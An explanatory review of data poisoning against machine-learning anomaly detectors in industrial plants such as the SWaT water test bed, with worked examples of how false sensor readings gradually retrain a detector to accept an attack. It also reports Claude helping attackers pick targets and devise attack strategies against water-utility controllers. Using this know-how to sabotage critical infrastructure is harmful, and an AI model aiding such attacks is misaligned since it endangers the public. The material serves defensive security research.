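# Data poisoning of industrial and Internet of Things sensors in AI-dependent critical infrastructure

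## How industrial sensors feed AI systems, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning is the deliberate falsification of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model later behaves wrongly. In power grids, water works and factories, most of that data comes from sensors that measure levels, flows, pressures, temperatures and voltages. Operators increasingly use machine learning to detect faults and intrusions, plan maintenance and forecast demand, and occasionally to help control the process itself. An attacker who can falsify sensor readings or the plant's stored records of them may therefore be able to corrupt these models.

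The sensors are part of an industrial control system, the set of sensors, controllers, actuators and computers that runs a physical process. These systems used to run on specialised hardware, isolated from other networks. That isolation has largely gone, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Plants now use ordinary network equipment, wireless links and remote access. Their devices often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, and many lack encryption or password protection. Internet of Things (IoT) sensors, which send their readings over a network, add more points of entry for attackers.

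### The path of one reading

The raw-water tank of the Secure Water Treatment test bed (SWaT), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), shows how a sensor reading travels. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes the equipment. A sensor labelled LIT-101 measures the water level. A motorised valve lets water in, a flow meter measures the inflow, and a pump sends water to the next stage.

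The sensor sends its reading over a local network to a controller, the dedicated computer that runs this stage of the plant. The controller compares the level with set points that engineers have chosen and uses the result to control the valve and the pump. This process is called a control loop. It runs without human help, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, depending on the process being controlled.

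The controller also sends the reading over a second network to a supervisory computer, which displays it to the operators. This layer is usually called SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. A server called a historian stores a copy of the reading. SWaT's historian logs one value per second for each of 51 sensors and actuators. A model that monitors the plant is typically trained on the historian's records and then checks live readings.

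An attacker can falsify the level at several points along this path. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) identifies the sensor and the controller as the usual targets. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) examines later points, including historian exports, archived readings and the files that engineers prepare for training. The point of attack determines who sees the false value. The table assumes a monitoring model that takes its live data from the supervisory network and its training data from the historian.

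| Where the level becomes false | Controller | Operators' live screen | Historian | Monitoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the sensor, or between sensor and controller | false | false | false | false, live and in later training |
| In the controller's report to the supervisory computer | true | false | false | false, live and in later training |
| In the historian's stored records | true | true | false | true live, false in later training |
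| In a copy of the records made for training | true | true | true | true live, false in later training |

If an attacker falsifies the value at the sensor, every system in the plant that uses the reading gets the same wrong tank level, and the controller acts on it. Kravchik and colleagues consider the sensor the most realistic position for an attacker, since sensors may be spread over a large area while the controller is in a guarded building. Spare sensors protect against a random fault but are less useful against an attack, because the sensors on one tank usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so someone who can reach one can often reach the others.

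Corruption inside the controller is worse in one respect, because the controller can send harmful commands to the valve while reporting a normal level to the supervisory computer. False values can also travel down to the controllers. In the SWaT experiments, Goh and colleagues altered packets on the network between the supervisory computer and the controllers, and the controllers acted on the false levels.

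Corrupted records are harder to notice, because the water and the valve behave properly and the screen is correct. The corruption can also be accidental. Ozbek and colleagues point out that a missing label or a misaligned time window can put readings from an attack into an archive of supposedly normal operation.

Some IoT sensors bypass the controller. For example, a vibration sensor on a pump may send its readings through a gateway to an analysis platform on site or in the cloud. A false reading from it would distort the maintenance model's output but not affect the control loop. Hazardous processes may also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. These systems have traditionally been physically separate from the ordinary controls, though NIST notes that some modern designs let the two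 communicate. A false value from LIT-101 would not reach a fully separate safety system.

### What AI does at each level of a plant

The most convenient overview of AI in industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published in December 2025. It groups the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant into levels.

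At level 0, field devices such as LIT-101 mainly supply data. At level 1, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally, balance loads or keep the process in a known safe state. At level 2, which supervises a single process, models search the supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators (listed in the guidance as quality control). At level 3, which covers the whole site, some models use the historian's records to predict when equipment will need maintenance, and others recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where large language models and AI agents are usually found. They streamline office work there, and other models compare plant data with office-network data to look for intruders.

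That table omits forecasting, although the guidance elsewhere mentions it as a common use of statistical models and reports that equipment makers now build in models that predict grid frequency. Forecasting may be the most consequential use for electricity companies. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on power-grid models, describes load forecasting, which predicts how much electricity customers will draw. Forecasting programs often fetch temperatures from an outside weather service, and an error of a single degree can shift the forecast considerably. Generators run unnecessarily if the forecast is too high, and the operator may have to cut customers off if it is too low.

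The table is poor evidence of how common each use is, because the agencies list "established and potential" uses together and do not count how many plants have adopted each. It does show that most of these models advise a person. At levels 2 and 3, an operator or a maintenance planner usually has to accept a wrong output before it moves a valve, whereas a wrong output from a model inside a controller can move the valve without human review.

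### How a detector learns what is normal

The anomaly detector deserves the closest look because it depends on sensor data and is also meant to detect false sensor data. Plants produce abundant normal data and very little data from attacks, so detectors commonly learn from normal operation alone and raise an alert when new readings depart from it. Depending on the method, "normal" is defined by the region that the training readings occupy, their density, the distance to the nearest of them, or a pattern that the model can reproduce. All of these methods share the weakness that they treat whatever is in the training record as normal, including an attack that nobody noticed.

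Kravchik and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input is a short sequence of readings from several sensors and actuators. The middle of the network holds fewer numbers than the input, so the network cannot just copy the readings. Training adjusts the network's weights until the squared difference between the readings and their reconstruction is small across the training data, which is possible only by exploiting regularities in the process. For instance, the tank level rises when the inlet valve is open and the pump is off. If the sensor reports a flat, low level under those conditions, the sequence fits no pattern the network has learned, and the network rebuilds it badly.

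The difference between the measured value and the model's value is the residual. Write y for the measured values at one moment, ŷ for the rebuilt ones and τ for the detection threshold. The rule in the study is then:

residual r = the largest |ŷ − y| among all sensors at that moment

alert if the smallest r in the recent window is greater than τ

One badly wrong sensor is enough to trigger an alert, because the detector uses the largest difference. The disagreement has to last, though, since the detector compares the smallest residual in the window with the threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the last three residuals are 0.05, 0.31 and 0.28. The detector stays silent because 0.05 is below the threshold. If the next residual is 0.30, the window holds 0.31, 0.28 and 0.30, and the alert goes off. This delay filters out brief spikes from noise or a starting pump, but it also gives an attacker a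 little time.

A lower threshold catches subtler attacks but produces more false alarms. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms in a plant can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, leading to further errors. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026), which presents its own detector, lists high false-alarm rates and drift among the main obstacles to using such systems outside the laboratory.

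Drift is slow change that isn't caused by an attack. Filters clog, pumps wear, demand changes with the season and engineers alter the production process. A detector trained on last year's data then produces large residuals during this year's normal operation. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained on older data from a test bed was useless on newer data from the same test bed.

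The remedy is retraining, which means updating the model with newly collected operating data. In the scheme that Kravchik and colleagues studied, only readings that raised no alert enter the new training set. This precaution is sensible, but it treats any reading the old detector didn't flag as clean, so a false reading that stays just under the detector's threshold also enters the training set.

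Researchers usually grade detectors by the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a test record contains 100 minutes of attack. A detector raises alerts during 80 minutes, and 60 of those minutes really belong to attacks. It has found 60 of the 100 attack minutes, a recall of 0.60, and 60 of its 80 alert minutes are correct, a precision of 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

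Plain accuracy would be misleading here because attacks are rare. In the version of the SWaT data that Ozbek and colleagues prepared, 12.14% of the samples come from attacks. A detector that never raised an alert would be right about 88% of the time but have an F1 of 0. One that raised an alert at every moment would have an F1 of about 0.22, which is a useful baseline for judging low scores reported in papers. An F1 computed moment by moment also gives long attacks more weight than short ones, so a detector can get a respectable score while completely missing several brief attacks.

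### Poisoning, evasion and false data injection

The simplest way for an attacker to make the tank overflow is to make LIT-101 report a low level while the tank fills, so that the controller leaves the inlet valve open. Feeding false measurements to a running system is called false data injection, and it works just as well in a plant with no machine learning. In a similar attack at SWaT, Goh and colleagues shut off the pump that empties the tank and held the level reading at a fixed value for 12 minutes. The readings took nearly two hours to settle.

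If the plant has an anomaly detector, a false reading this crude will probably trigger it. In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts false readings that the trained model will accept, without interfering with its training. This can be difficult because the false level has to agree with the inflow, the valve position and the pump state, and the attacker may control only one of the four. Kravchik and colleagues turned to poisoning partly because earlier research had found that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors might struggle to do serious physical damage while evading a neural detector.

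Data poisoning starts before the overflow, possibly weeks before. The attacker supplies false levels that are not unusual enough to raise an alert and waits for the model to be retrained on them. The new model reconstructs such levels a little better than the old one did, so the next false levels can be slightly further from normal. If this continues undetected for long enough, the detector may come to accept the reading that the attacker needs for the overflow. An attacker who can reach the historian or the training files could instead insert suitable records directly.

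The detector computes a score g(y, w) from the readings y and its learned weights w, and raises an alarm only when g exceeds a threshold τ. Evasion changes y without changing w. Poisoning changes the training data, and through it w, until the planned attack scores below τ. False data injection does not have to involve g.

In their review, Agah and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by timing but write both with one formula, in which the attacker looks for the small disturbance δ that maximises the model's error, L(θ, x + δ, y). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for its input and y for its output. The shared formula obscures why poisoning is harder to calculate. In evasion θ stays fixed, but in poisoning θ depends on the altered data, so the attacker has to work out what training will do. Agah and colleagues also found far more research on evasion than on poisoning in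 power grids, which they attributed to a widespread assumption that training is secure.

The three terms describe the effects of a false value, and one value can have more than one effect. A false level reading from a sensor deceives the controller immediately. If it raises no alert, the historian stores it, and it becomes poisoned training data at the next retraining, even if the attacker didn't intend that. Agah and colleagues noticed this overlap in the literature and suggested that "poisoning" belongs more specifically to machine learning. Some attacks combine the stages deliberately. A backdoor, for example, is a response planted during training that appears only when a chosen pattern is present, so the attacker must influence both the training data and the later live data.

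Poisoning attacks differ in aim as well as method. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes attacks on integrity, which make a model err in the way the attacker wants, from attacks on availability, which deny others timely and reliable use of it. In the tank example, an integrity attack would train the detector to raise no alert during the overflow. An availability attack would train it so badly that it raises alerts about ordinary water levels, until the operators ignore it or switch it off. Such false alarms may defeat an attempt to hide an overflow, which is why Kravchik and colleagues count a poisoning attack as successful only if the detector also raises no alerts on normal data.

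In the taxonomy, "service" means the service that the model provides, not the water supply that a water company's customers care about. A useless detector does not by itself stop the pumps. A false high water-level reading could stop the inflow even with no model involved, because the controller acts on the reading.

### The standard test beds

Few operators would let researchers attack a working plant, so most experiments rely on a handful of test beds and simulations. The most familiar, SWaT, produces 5 gallons (about 19 litres) of water a minute in six stages: intake, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, chlorine removal with ultraviolet light, reverse osmosis and storage. Its best-known data set dates from December 2015 and covers seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while SUTD's page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41, so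 studies that cite different totals may well use the same data.

Some quirks of the SWaT records matter for poisoning research. The original "normal" file began with 30 minutes in which staff were draining a tank for maintenance, and SUTD released a version without them in 2018. The attack records contain the spoofed readings of the attacked sensors, not the true ones. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the true levels, found the results too imprecise, and imitated the attacks on normal data instead. SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists new SWaT sets from February and March 2026, but much of the published work still uses the 2015 data.

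WADI, the Water Distribution test bed, extends SWaT from treatment to delivery. It receives part of SWaT's water. *MAD-GAN* (2019), a paper on anomaly detection, describes it as supplying two elevated reservoirs and six consumer tanks according to a preset demand pattern. The main data set covers 14 normal days and two days with 15 attacks in total, and includes readings from 123 sensors and actuators. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the plant was unstable for parts of that time, and a 2019 revision removed the affected readings.

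The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL) began as a competition to find attacks in simulated data from C-Town. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*, the paper on the contest, describes C-Town as a real, medium-sized water distribution system. SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* offers one simulated year without attacks and about six months with several attacks, some only approximately labelled. Each record has 43 columns of tank levels, pressures, and pump and valve states. WaterFutures, a project that distributes the benchmark for use in Python, warns that attackers may also have manipulated these readings.

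Engineers at the Eastman Chemical Company published the Tennessee Eastman process, a computer simulation of a chemical plant, in 1993 as a problem for control researchers. It models a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor, with 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust. The simulated plant shuts itself down when certain values, such as the reactor pressure, cross a safety limit, so researchers can test, without endangering a real reactor, whether false data forces a shutdown.

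## Three views of how serious the threat is

Specialists disagree about how much the operator of a real water works should worry about data poisoning. Test-bed experiments can show whether a poisoned detector misses an attack, but they can't settle that question. Some researchers think that learning from plant data opens a new route of attack. Some control engineers see an old problem, untrusted measurements, for which they already have good solutions. Analysts who study real incidents tend to think that most attackers lack the knowledge for such an elaborate attack and have easier ways to do harm.

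These groups seldom respond to one another directly. The engineers' case comes largely from general remarks about AI in control systems, and the incident analysts write about intrusions and sabotage, so applying either group's arguments to data poisoning requires some inference.

### Learning from plant data opens a new route of attack

Ozbek and colleagues argue that contaminated training data "distorts the learned notion of normality itself". A poisoned detector stays wrong until someone retrains it on clean data, whereas an evasion attack has to evade detection every time. Finding clean data may be difficult if the plant used the same detector to screen its records.

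The damage may also be hard to trace. In Ozbek and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has access only while engineers prepare the detector's training data, which could be months before the physical attack begins. The altered records would look like ordinary plant history, and there might be no malicious program for investigators to find. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives the most alarming version of this argument, in which a poisoned model passes every test, operators come to trust it, and it fails only under conditions the attacker chose.

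This argument is stronger for corrupted records than for corrupted sensors. An attacker who corrupts a sensor, as in the scheme Kravchik and colleagues studied, must keep control of it throughout retraining, and an engineer who inspects it during that time might discover the tampering.

Agah and colleagues argue that poisoning is a serious threat to power grids. Renewable generation and extreme weather keep changing how a grid behaves, so its models need fast and frequent updates, and each update is another opportunity to insert false data. They also doubt that the usual defence of training in one secure place will remain available. In federated learning, for example, several participants train a shared model while keeping their own data private. A corrupted participant has less influence on the result, but an attacker has more participants to target. They add that papers on poisoning offer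 new defences less often than papers on evasion do.

A common objection is that these studies assume the attacker knows too much. Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's learned weights and its retraining schedule. They reply that states often sponsor attacks on industrial control systems, so a very well-informed adversary is "not unrealistic". However, they concede that the detectors have "a certain inherent robustness". Poisoning often required more false data than the original training set contained, and injecting that much takes long enough that operators could notice the attack or normal changes in the process could disrupt it.

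A related worry is that someone might steal a plant's data and use it to plan an attack. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes researchers who trained models of a water-treatment test bed using only records from its historian, the database that logs operating data. A search program then tried random combinations of settings on the simulated plant to find those that made a tank overflow fastest. It found 27 attacks, and further tests showed that attacks found this way also worked on the physical test bed. Offline mechanical protection, which the test bed lacked, might have prevented some of the damage.

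Cary and Cebul want operators to guard the historian because an attacker could learn from its contents how the plant works and how to break it. That is a reason to keep outsiders from reading the records, but poisoning them requires the ability to change them, which an intruder with a stolen read-only account wouldn't have.

Cary and Cebul's other concern is false alarms. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered the data reaching a detector, and the detector raised many alerts while the process ran normally. Cary and Cebul expect operators who face many false alerts to make the detector less sensitive or start ignoring it, a reaction known as alert fatigue. They cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where many simultaneous alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening. The experiment used an evasion attack, but such an attack could also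 make poisoning easier. Kravchik and colleagues found that a low detection threshold makes a detector harder to poison, so operators who raise the threshold to reduce false alarms would lose some of that protection.

### Engineers already know how to handle untrusted measurements

Sensors freeze, corrode and lose calibration even when no one attacks them, and engineers have long designed plants to cope with these faults. On this view, it matters little whether a false reading also misleads a learning model, as long as intruders can't reach the equipment and no wrong output can push the process past a safe limit.

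Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), argues for keeping intruders out. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he says that a company following the ISA/IEC 62443 security standards for industrial control systems "should have little risk from embedded AI". Under these standards, an operator divides the plant's network into zones and allows communication between them only along defined paths, called conduits. The network blocks everything the operator hasn't explicitly permitted. If an AI function inside the control software has no permission to communicate outside its zone, it can't send plant data to an outside server, and outsiders have no direct path to it.

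Two people at Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, express a similar view in the same article. Lee Coffey, a marketing manager, says that AI "doesn't fundamentally change how cybersecurity should be managed". Lauren Blocker, who sells cybersecurity services, recommends watching for unexpected changes to configurations, process variables and access rights, even when an authenticated account makes them. Blocker's advice is more useful against poisoning, because an intruder who falsifies the historian's records may well be using a legitimate login.

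Physical protection limits what an attacker can achieve after getting in. Cary and Cebul give the example of a pipeline's pressure-release valve, which responds to the actual pressure, whatever the sensors report. A remote attacker can't disable the valve because it has no network connection. They also describe an experiment in which a neural network generated false sensor readings that a detector accepted. They doubt this would work as well against a more sensitive detector, or in a plant that normally runs well away from its unsafe limits. The false readings went to a single controller, so the damage could not spread beyond the equipment it ran.

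Other established measures protect the data itself. Control Design's *AI introduces cybersecurity questions in industrial controls* recommends encrypting sensor data and signing it digitally to verify its source. It also recommends strict limits on safety-critical behaviour, such as reaction times, so a model can't learn to exceed them.

Reynolds's argument doesn't fully address poisoning, because it covers which devices may communicate but not whether their readings are true. A false level reading from LIT-101 travels along paths the operator has approved. Zones make the sensor harder to reach over the network, but they don't check the water level. Signatures can show that a reading came from the right sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but they can't show that it is true. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) points out that an attacker could change a sensor's calibration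 or influence it from outside, and the sensor would then sign a false value. Spare sensors help only if the attacker can't reach them too.

Independent safety systems are the strongest part of the engineers' case, because they can work even when the detector and the ordinary sensors are wrong. But they do little about errors that stay within safe limits, such as a poor load forecast or a badly timed repair. CISA and its partner agencies, which wrote the guidance on AI in industrial plants, are also more concerned than Reynolds. They count model drift and bypassed safety processes among the "significant risks" of adding AI.

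### Attackers lack plant knowledge and have easier options

The main evidence for this view comes from *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team at the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky. It describes many recent attempts to interfere with industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The notable exception was an attacker who disabled a refrigeration unit at an Israeli food plant and showed considerable understanding of how such systems work.

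Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* states the conclusion more strongly than Kaspersky does. It argues that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but knowing which valve positions will destroy a compressor requires refrigeration engineering. The article calls that knowledge "the scarce ingredient".

Cary and Cebul use a pipeline to illustrate what the industry calls process comprehension. To burst the pipe, an attacker must know how much pressure it can take, which pumps serve that section, how to command them and which safety features could stop the attack. Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. An attacker who poisons the data must also know how the detector will respond to false readings and roughly when the plant will retrain it. Cary and Cebul observed that using machine learning in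 an attack raises the technical skill required, and attacking a machine-learning model surely does too.

Evgeny Goncharov, the head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, says in Kaspersky's *The beginning of 2026 showed an increase in cyberattacks* that attackers are realising that targeting a company's industrial systems "is not rocket science". This is compatible with his team's seemingly contrary statement if the two concern different aims. Halting production can be as simple as locking the computers that a factory depends on, while damaging a chosen machine takes specialist knowledge. Attackers who only want to halt production have no use for poisoning, and few of those who want to damage a chosen machine could carry it out.

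Many victims are also easy targets. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) says the organisations that suffered most were those that had given too little attention to securing their automation, usually for economic reasons. Its examples include fuel-tank gauges that anyone could reach online without a password. An intruder who can change the displayed fuel level directly has little reason to spend weeks retraining a model, and the site may not have one.

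The seriousness of the threat also depends on attackers' motives. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that organised criminals generally want money and have little interest in causing physical harm.

The weakness of this view is that attackers may not lack the knowledge for long. Kaspersky's own analysts expect AI tools to make up for it soon. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attack strategies against a type of controller that water utilities use. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) covers a US government warning that attackers already use AI to write scripts for breaking into controllers.

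Help Net Security describes an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target but the attacker failed to get through it. The article says the model supplied "exactly the ingredient" that had been in short supply. By the article's own definition, that ingredient is knowledge of the plant. Recognising a gateway can help an attacker gain access, but it is far from knowing which valve will wreck a compressor. The tests Jones describes are more worrying in this respect because they concerned attack strategies.

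Attackers can also acquire the knowledge through patient study. The industrial security company Dragos, cited by TechTarget, found several groups mapping control loops and learning how to disrupt physical processes. SANS, a security training organisation, also describes attackers moving from broad scanning to deliberate study, though it too draws on Dragos. Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, so anyone determined enough could learn about these loops. Cary and Cebul's 2020 assessment now looks too reassuring. They judged that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit from using machine learning to model a plant.

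### Questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, and evidence exists on each of them.

- Can a few false sensors retrain a detector without anyone noticing? The same researchers have reported different answers. Kravchik and Shabtai found in 2020 that their detector withstood poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT records. A year later, working with Biggio, they succeeded with most of the seven attacks they tried.
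- Does corrupted stored data matter as much? An intruder in the historian could alter weeks of readings at once, without having to control a sensor for weeks. But Ozbek and colleagues found that some types of detector remain fairly stable when attack data enters their training records.
- Can false data stop a service? Engineers rely on safety systems to shut down a process that appears dangerous. If a false reading can trigger the same shutdown, the attacker may be able to cut off the water or electricity without damaging anything.
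- Can validation find the false data? Readings designed to poison a detector have already passed that detector's own check. The engineers' confidence depends on having some other check that the attacker can't also satisfy, such as comparing a tank's reported level with a separate measurement of its inflow.
- Would attackers bother? A criminal seeking a quick ransom almost certainly wouldn't. A state that wanted to cause damage while the plant's detector stayed silent might, particularly if it already had access to the sensors and several months to spare.

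## Can false readings retrain a detector to accept an attack?

A detector much simpler than an autoencoder can show how gradual poisoning works. Suppose it monitors one tank level, has learned a mean of 50, and raises an alert when a reading differs from that mean by more than 2. Each retraining moves the mean a quarter of the way towards the new readings, provided they raised no alert.

An attacker wants this detector to accept a reading of 60. Sending 60 straight away would raise an alert and leave the detector's mean unchanged, so the attacker sends 52, the highest reading that passes. The mean rises by a quarter of the difference, to 50.5, so the next false reading can be 52.5.

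| Retraining | False reading | Mean afterwards | Range accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50.5 | 48.5 to 52.5 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 51 | 49 to 53 |
| 5 | 54 | 52.5 | 50.5 to 54.5 |
| 16 | 59.5 | 58 | 56 to 60 |

After 16 retrainings, the detector accepts a reading of 60. Halving the tolerance from 2 to 1 would more than double the number of retrainings needed, to 36, because the mean would move only 0.25 each time and would have to reach 59.

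Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* that the attacker's best strategy against such detectors is to place every false reading at the very edge of what the detector accepts, in the direction of the planned attack. If each new point has a weight of 1/n, k poisoned points move the mean by k/n tolerances. In the toy example, n is 4 and the mean has to move 8 units, or 4 tolerances, so the attacker needs 16 points.

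The attack is far harder if the detector averages over every point it has ever accepted. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, and k points move the mean by at most ln(1 + k/n) tolerances. The attacker would need at least 215 points instead of 16, or more than 32,000 instead of 36 with the smaller tolerance. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to drift.

Genuine data also slows the attacker. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new data, and the rest stays centred on the original mean and is always accepted. The genuine readings pull the mean back, so on average it moves at most ν/(1 − ν) tolerances from its original value. An attacker who supplied half the data could move the mean only to 52 on average, and getting 60 accepted would take more than 80% of the data. Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on web traffic, where ordinary visitors keep sending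 genuine requests. A falsified level sensor sends no genuine readings, so the only genuine data that can slow the attacker is any older data the operator mixes into the training set.

One flaw in the toy attack is that from the fifth retraining on, the tank's true level of 50 would raise an alert, because the attacker has moved the accepted range without widening it. The detector couldn't recover by itself, since it never learns from readings that raise alerts. An autoencoder is a better target in this respect because it can learn to rebuild more than one pattern, so an attacker can hope to make it accept both the false level and normal operation.

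### The attack as an optimisation problem

Kravchik and colleagues formulated that aim as a mathematical problem in 2021. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends the study with more data and keeps the same formulation.

The attacker in these studies controls one or more sensors and can make them report anything, but can't get into the network between the controller and the supervisory computer, so the controller and the detector receive the same false value. Several earlier studies of evasion let the attacker send one false value to the controller and a different one to the detector. However, the attacker here has full knowledge of the detector. As in the toy example, only readings that raise no alert enter the training set.

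Write A for the planned attack, P for the poison, T for the clean training data and V for some normal readings that the researchers set aside for checking. The problem is then:

choose P to make L(A, w\*) as small as possible,

where w\* are the weights that minimise the training error on T and P together,

while g(P, w\*) ≤ τ and g(V, w\*) ≤ τ.

L(A, w\*) is the retrained network's error in reconstructing the planned attack. The smaller this error, the more normal the attack looks to the detector. g is the detector's usual score, and τ is its usual threshold. The two conditions at the end require that neither the poison nor normal operation raises an alert. The toy attack breaks the condition on normal operation.

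The problem has two levels because the attacker chooses the poison P, but training determines the network's weights w\*. To evaluate each candidate P, the attacker must work out what the network would learn from it.

The conditions as written apply to the final detector, but in a plant the poison would have to get past whichever detector was running when it arrived. The researchers therefore built P one sample at a time, testing new samples along the way. This made the calculation manageable, but it also means a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable poison exists.

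Each sample in these experiments contains many readings. The network reconstructs short, overlapping sequences, so changing one reading affects its output for several sequences. To look natural, a sample of a repeating signal has to cover at least one full cycle, such as a tank filling and emptying.

Interpolation, one of two methods the researchers tried for finding the poison, is similar to the toy attack. It blends the normal signal with the planned attack, moves as far towards the attack as it can without triggering the detector, retrains the detector and repeats. It doesn't use the network's weights, but the attacker still needs a copy of the detector to test the blends.

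The gradient-based method calculates how a small change in the poison would change the trained weights, and how that would change the error on the planned attack. By the chain rule:

effect of P on the attack error = (effect of P on w\*) × (effect of w\* on the attack error)

The effect of the poison P on the trained weights w\* is difficult to calculate because the weights result from many small training steps. Kravchik and colleagues calculated it by running the training backwards and adding up the poison's influence on each step. An iteration of this method took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as an iteration of interpolation.

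### How much poison the attacks needed

The researchers began with artificial signals, a set of related sine waves with some noise, and briefly raised one of them to imitate an attack. Raising a signal at its lowest point was much easier to hide than raising it at its peak, because the false values stayed within the sensor's usual range and the network had seen similar values at other times.

Given unlimited time, either method could make the detector accept almost any attack, as the toy example suggests. The practical obstacle was the amount of poison needed. One attack took 123 poisoned samples, while the whole original training set was equivalent to 10. Kravchik and colleagues considered very long campaigns impractical and stopped every search after 300 iterations.

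They then simulated seven attacks from the SWaT records, all involving a false water level. The detector modelled only three or four signals for each attack, such as a tank's level, its inflow, the inlet valve and the pump, and the attacker could falsify only the level. Each cell in the table lists how many poisoning samples were needed when the network rebuilt sequences of 2, 10, 20 and 30 readings.

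| Attack | False water level | Threshold | Interpolation | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LIT-101 rises slowly | 0.1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 11, 9 |
| 7 | LIT-301 jumps very high | 0.2 | 1, 1, 6, 15 | 1, 9, 21, 11 |
| 16 | LIT-301 falls slowly | 0.1 | 3, failed, failed, failed | 1, failed, failed, failed |
| 31 | LIT-401 drops low | 0.1 | 11, 31, 29, 39 | failed at all lengths |
| 32 | LIT-301 jumps very high | 0.2 | 1, 3, 5, 5 | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
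| 33 | LIT-101 jumps high | 0.2 | 2, 3, 11, 19 | 1, 6, 9, failed |
| 36 | LIT-101 drops very low | 0.2 | 1, 2, 35, 32 | 1, 4, 8, 9 |

The attacker succeeded in 45 of the 56 combinations, and 24 of those successes took five samples or fewer. The detectors therefore look rather weaker than the researchers suggest when they call them inherently robust, a description that better fits the results on the artificial signals.

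Longer sequences and a lower threshold generally meant more work for the attacker. At the usual threshold of 0.2, one or two samples were enough to hide attacks 3 and 16 at every sequence length, because their slow changes already looked almost normal. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1 to make the test harder, attack 16 failed at every length except the shortest.

A threshold of 0.2 is generous. The researchers scaled each signal so that its normal range had a width of 1, which means a reading could be wrong by a fifth of that range without triggering an alert. They found that a threshold as low as 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT. The easy successes therefore reflect the loose threshold as much as the power of poisoning.

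On SWaT, the gradient-based method never succeeded in any case where interpolation had failed. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that its small steps suit closely related signals, such as their sine waves, and that larger steps work better on real sensors, whose signals are more loosely related.

The 2022 study added two attacks from BATADAL, both of which report a low tank level to cause an overflow. Interpolation needed 1, 1, 2 and 8 samples at the four sequence lengths, from shortest to longest. The gradient-based method needed 1, 1 and 40 samples at the first three and failed at the longest. For an attack on WADI that falsifies a level to increase chemical dosing, interpolation needed 1, 2 and 3 samples and again failed only at the longest length. The gradient-based method succeeded at that length with 32 samples but needed 135 at the shortest, which ought to have been the easiest.

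The researchers retrained the detector after each poisoning step, so these counts are easier to interpret as numbers of retrainings. If every sample needs its own retraining, the 39 samples for attack 31 would take less than six weeks with daily retraining, about nine months with weekly retraining, and more than three years with monthly retraining. An attack that needs one sample is practical on any of these schedules, but one that needs 39 is probably impractical in a plant that retrains monthly.

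### When the attacker's knowledge is imperfect

All the results so far assume that the attacker has an exact copy of the detector. In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues relaxed this assumption by calculating poisoned data for one detector and using it against another, but only on the artificial signals.

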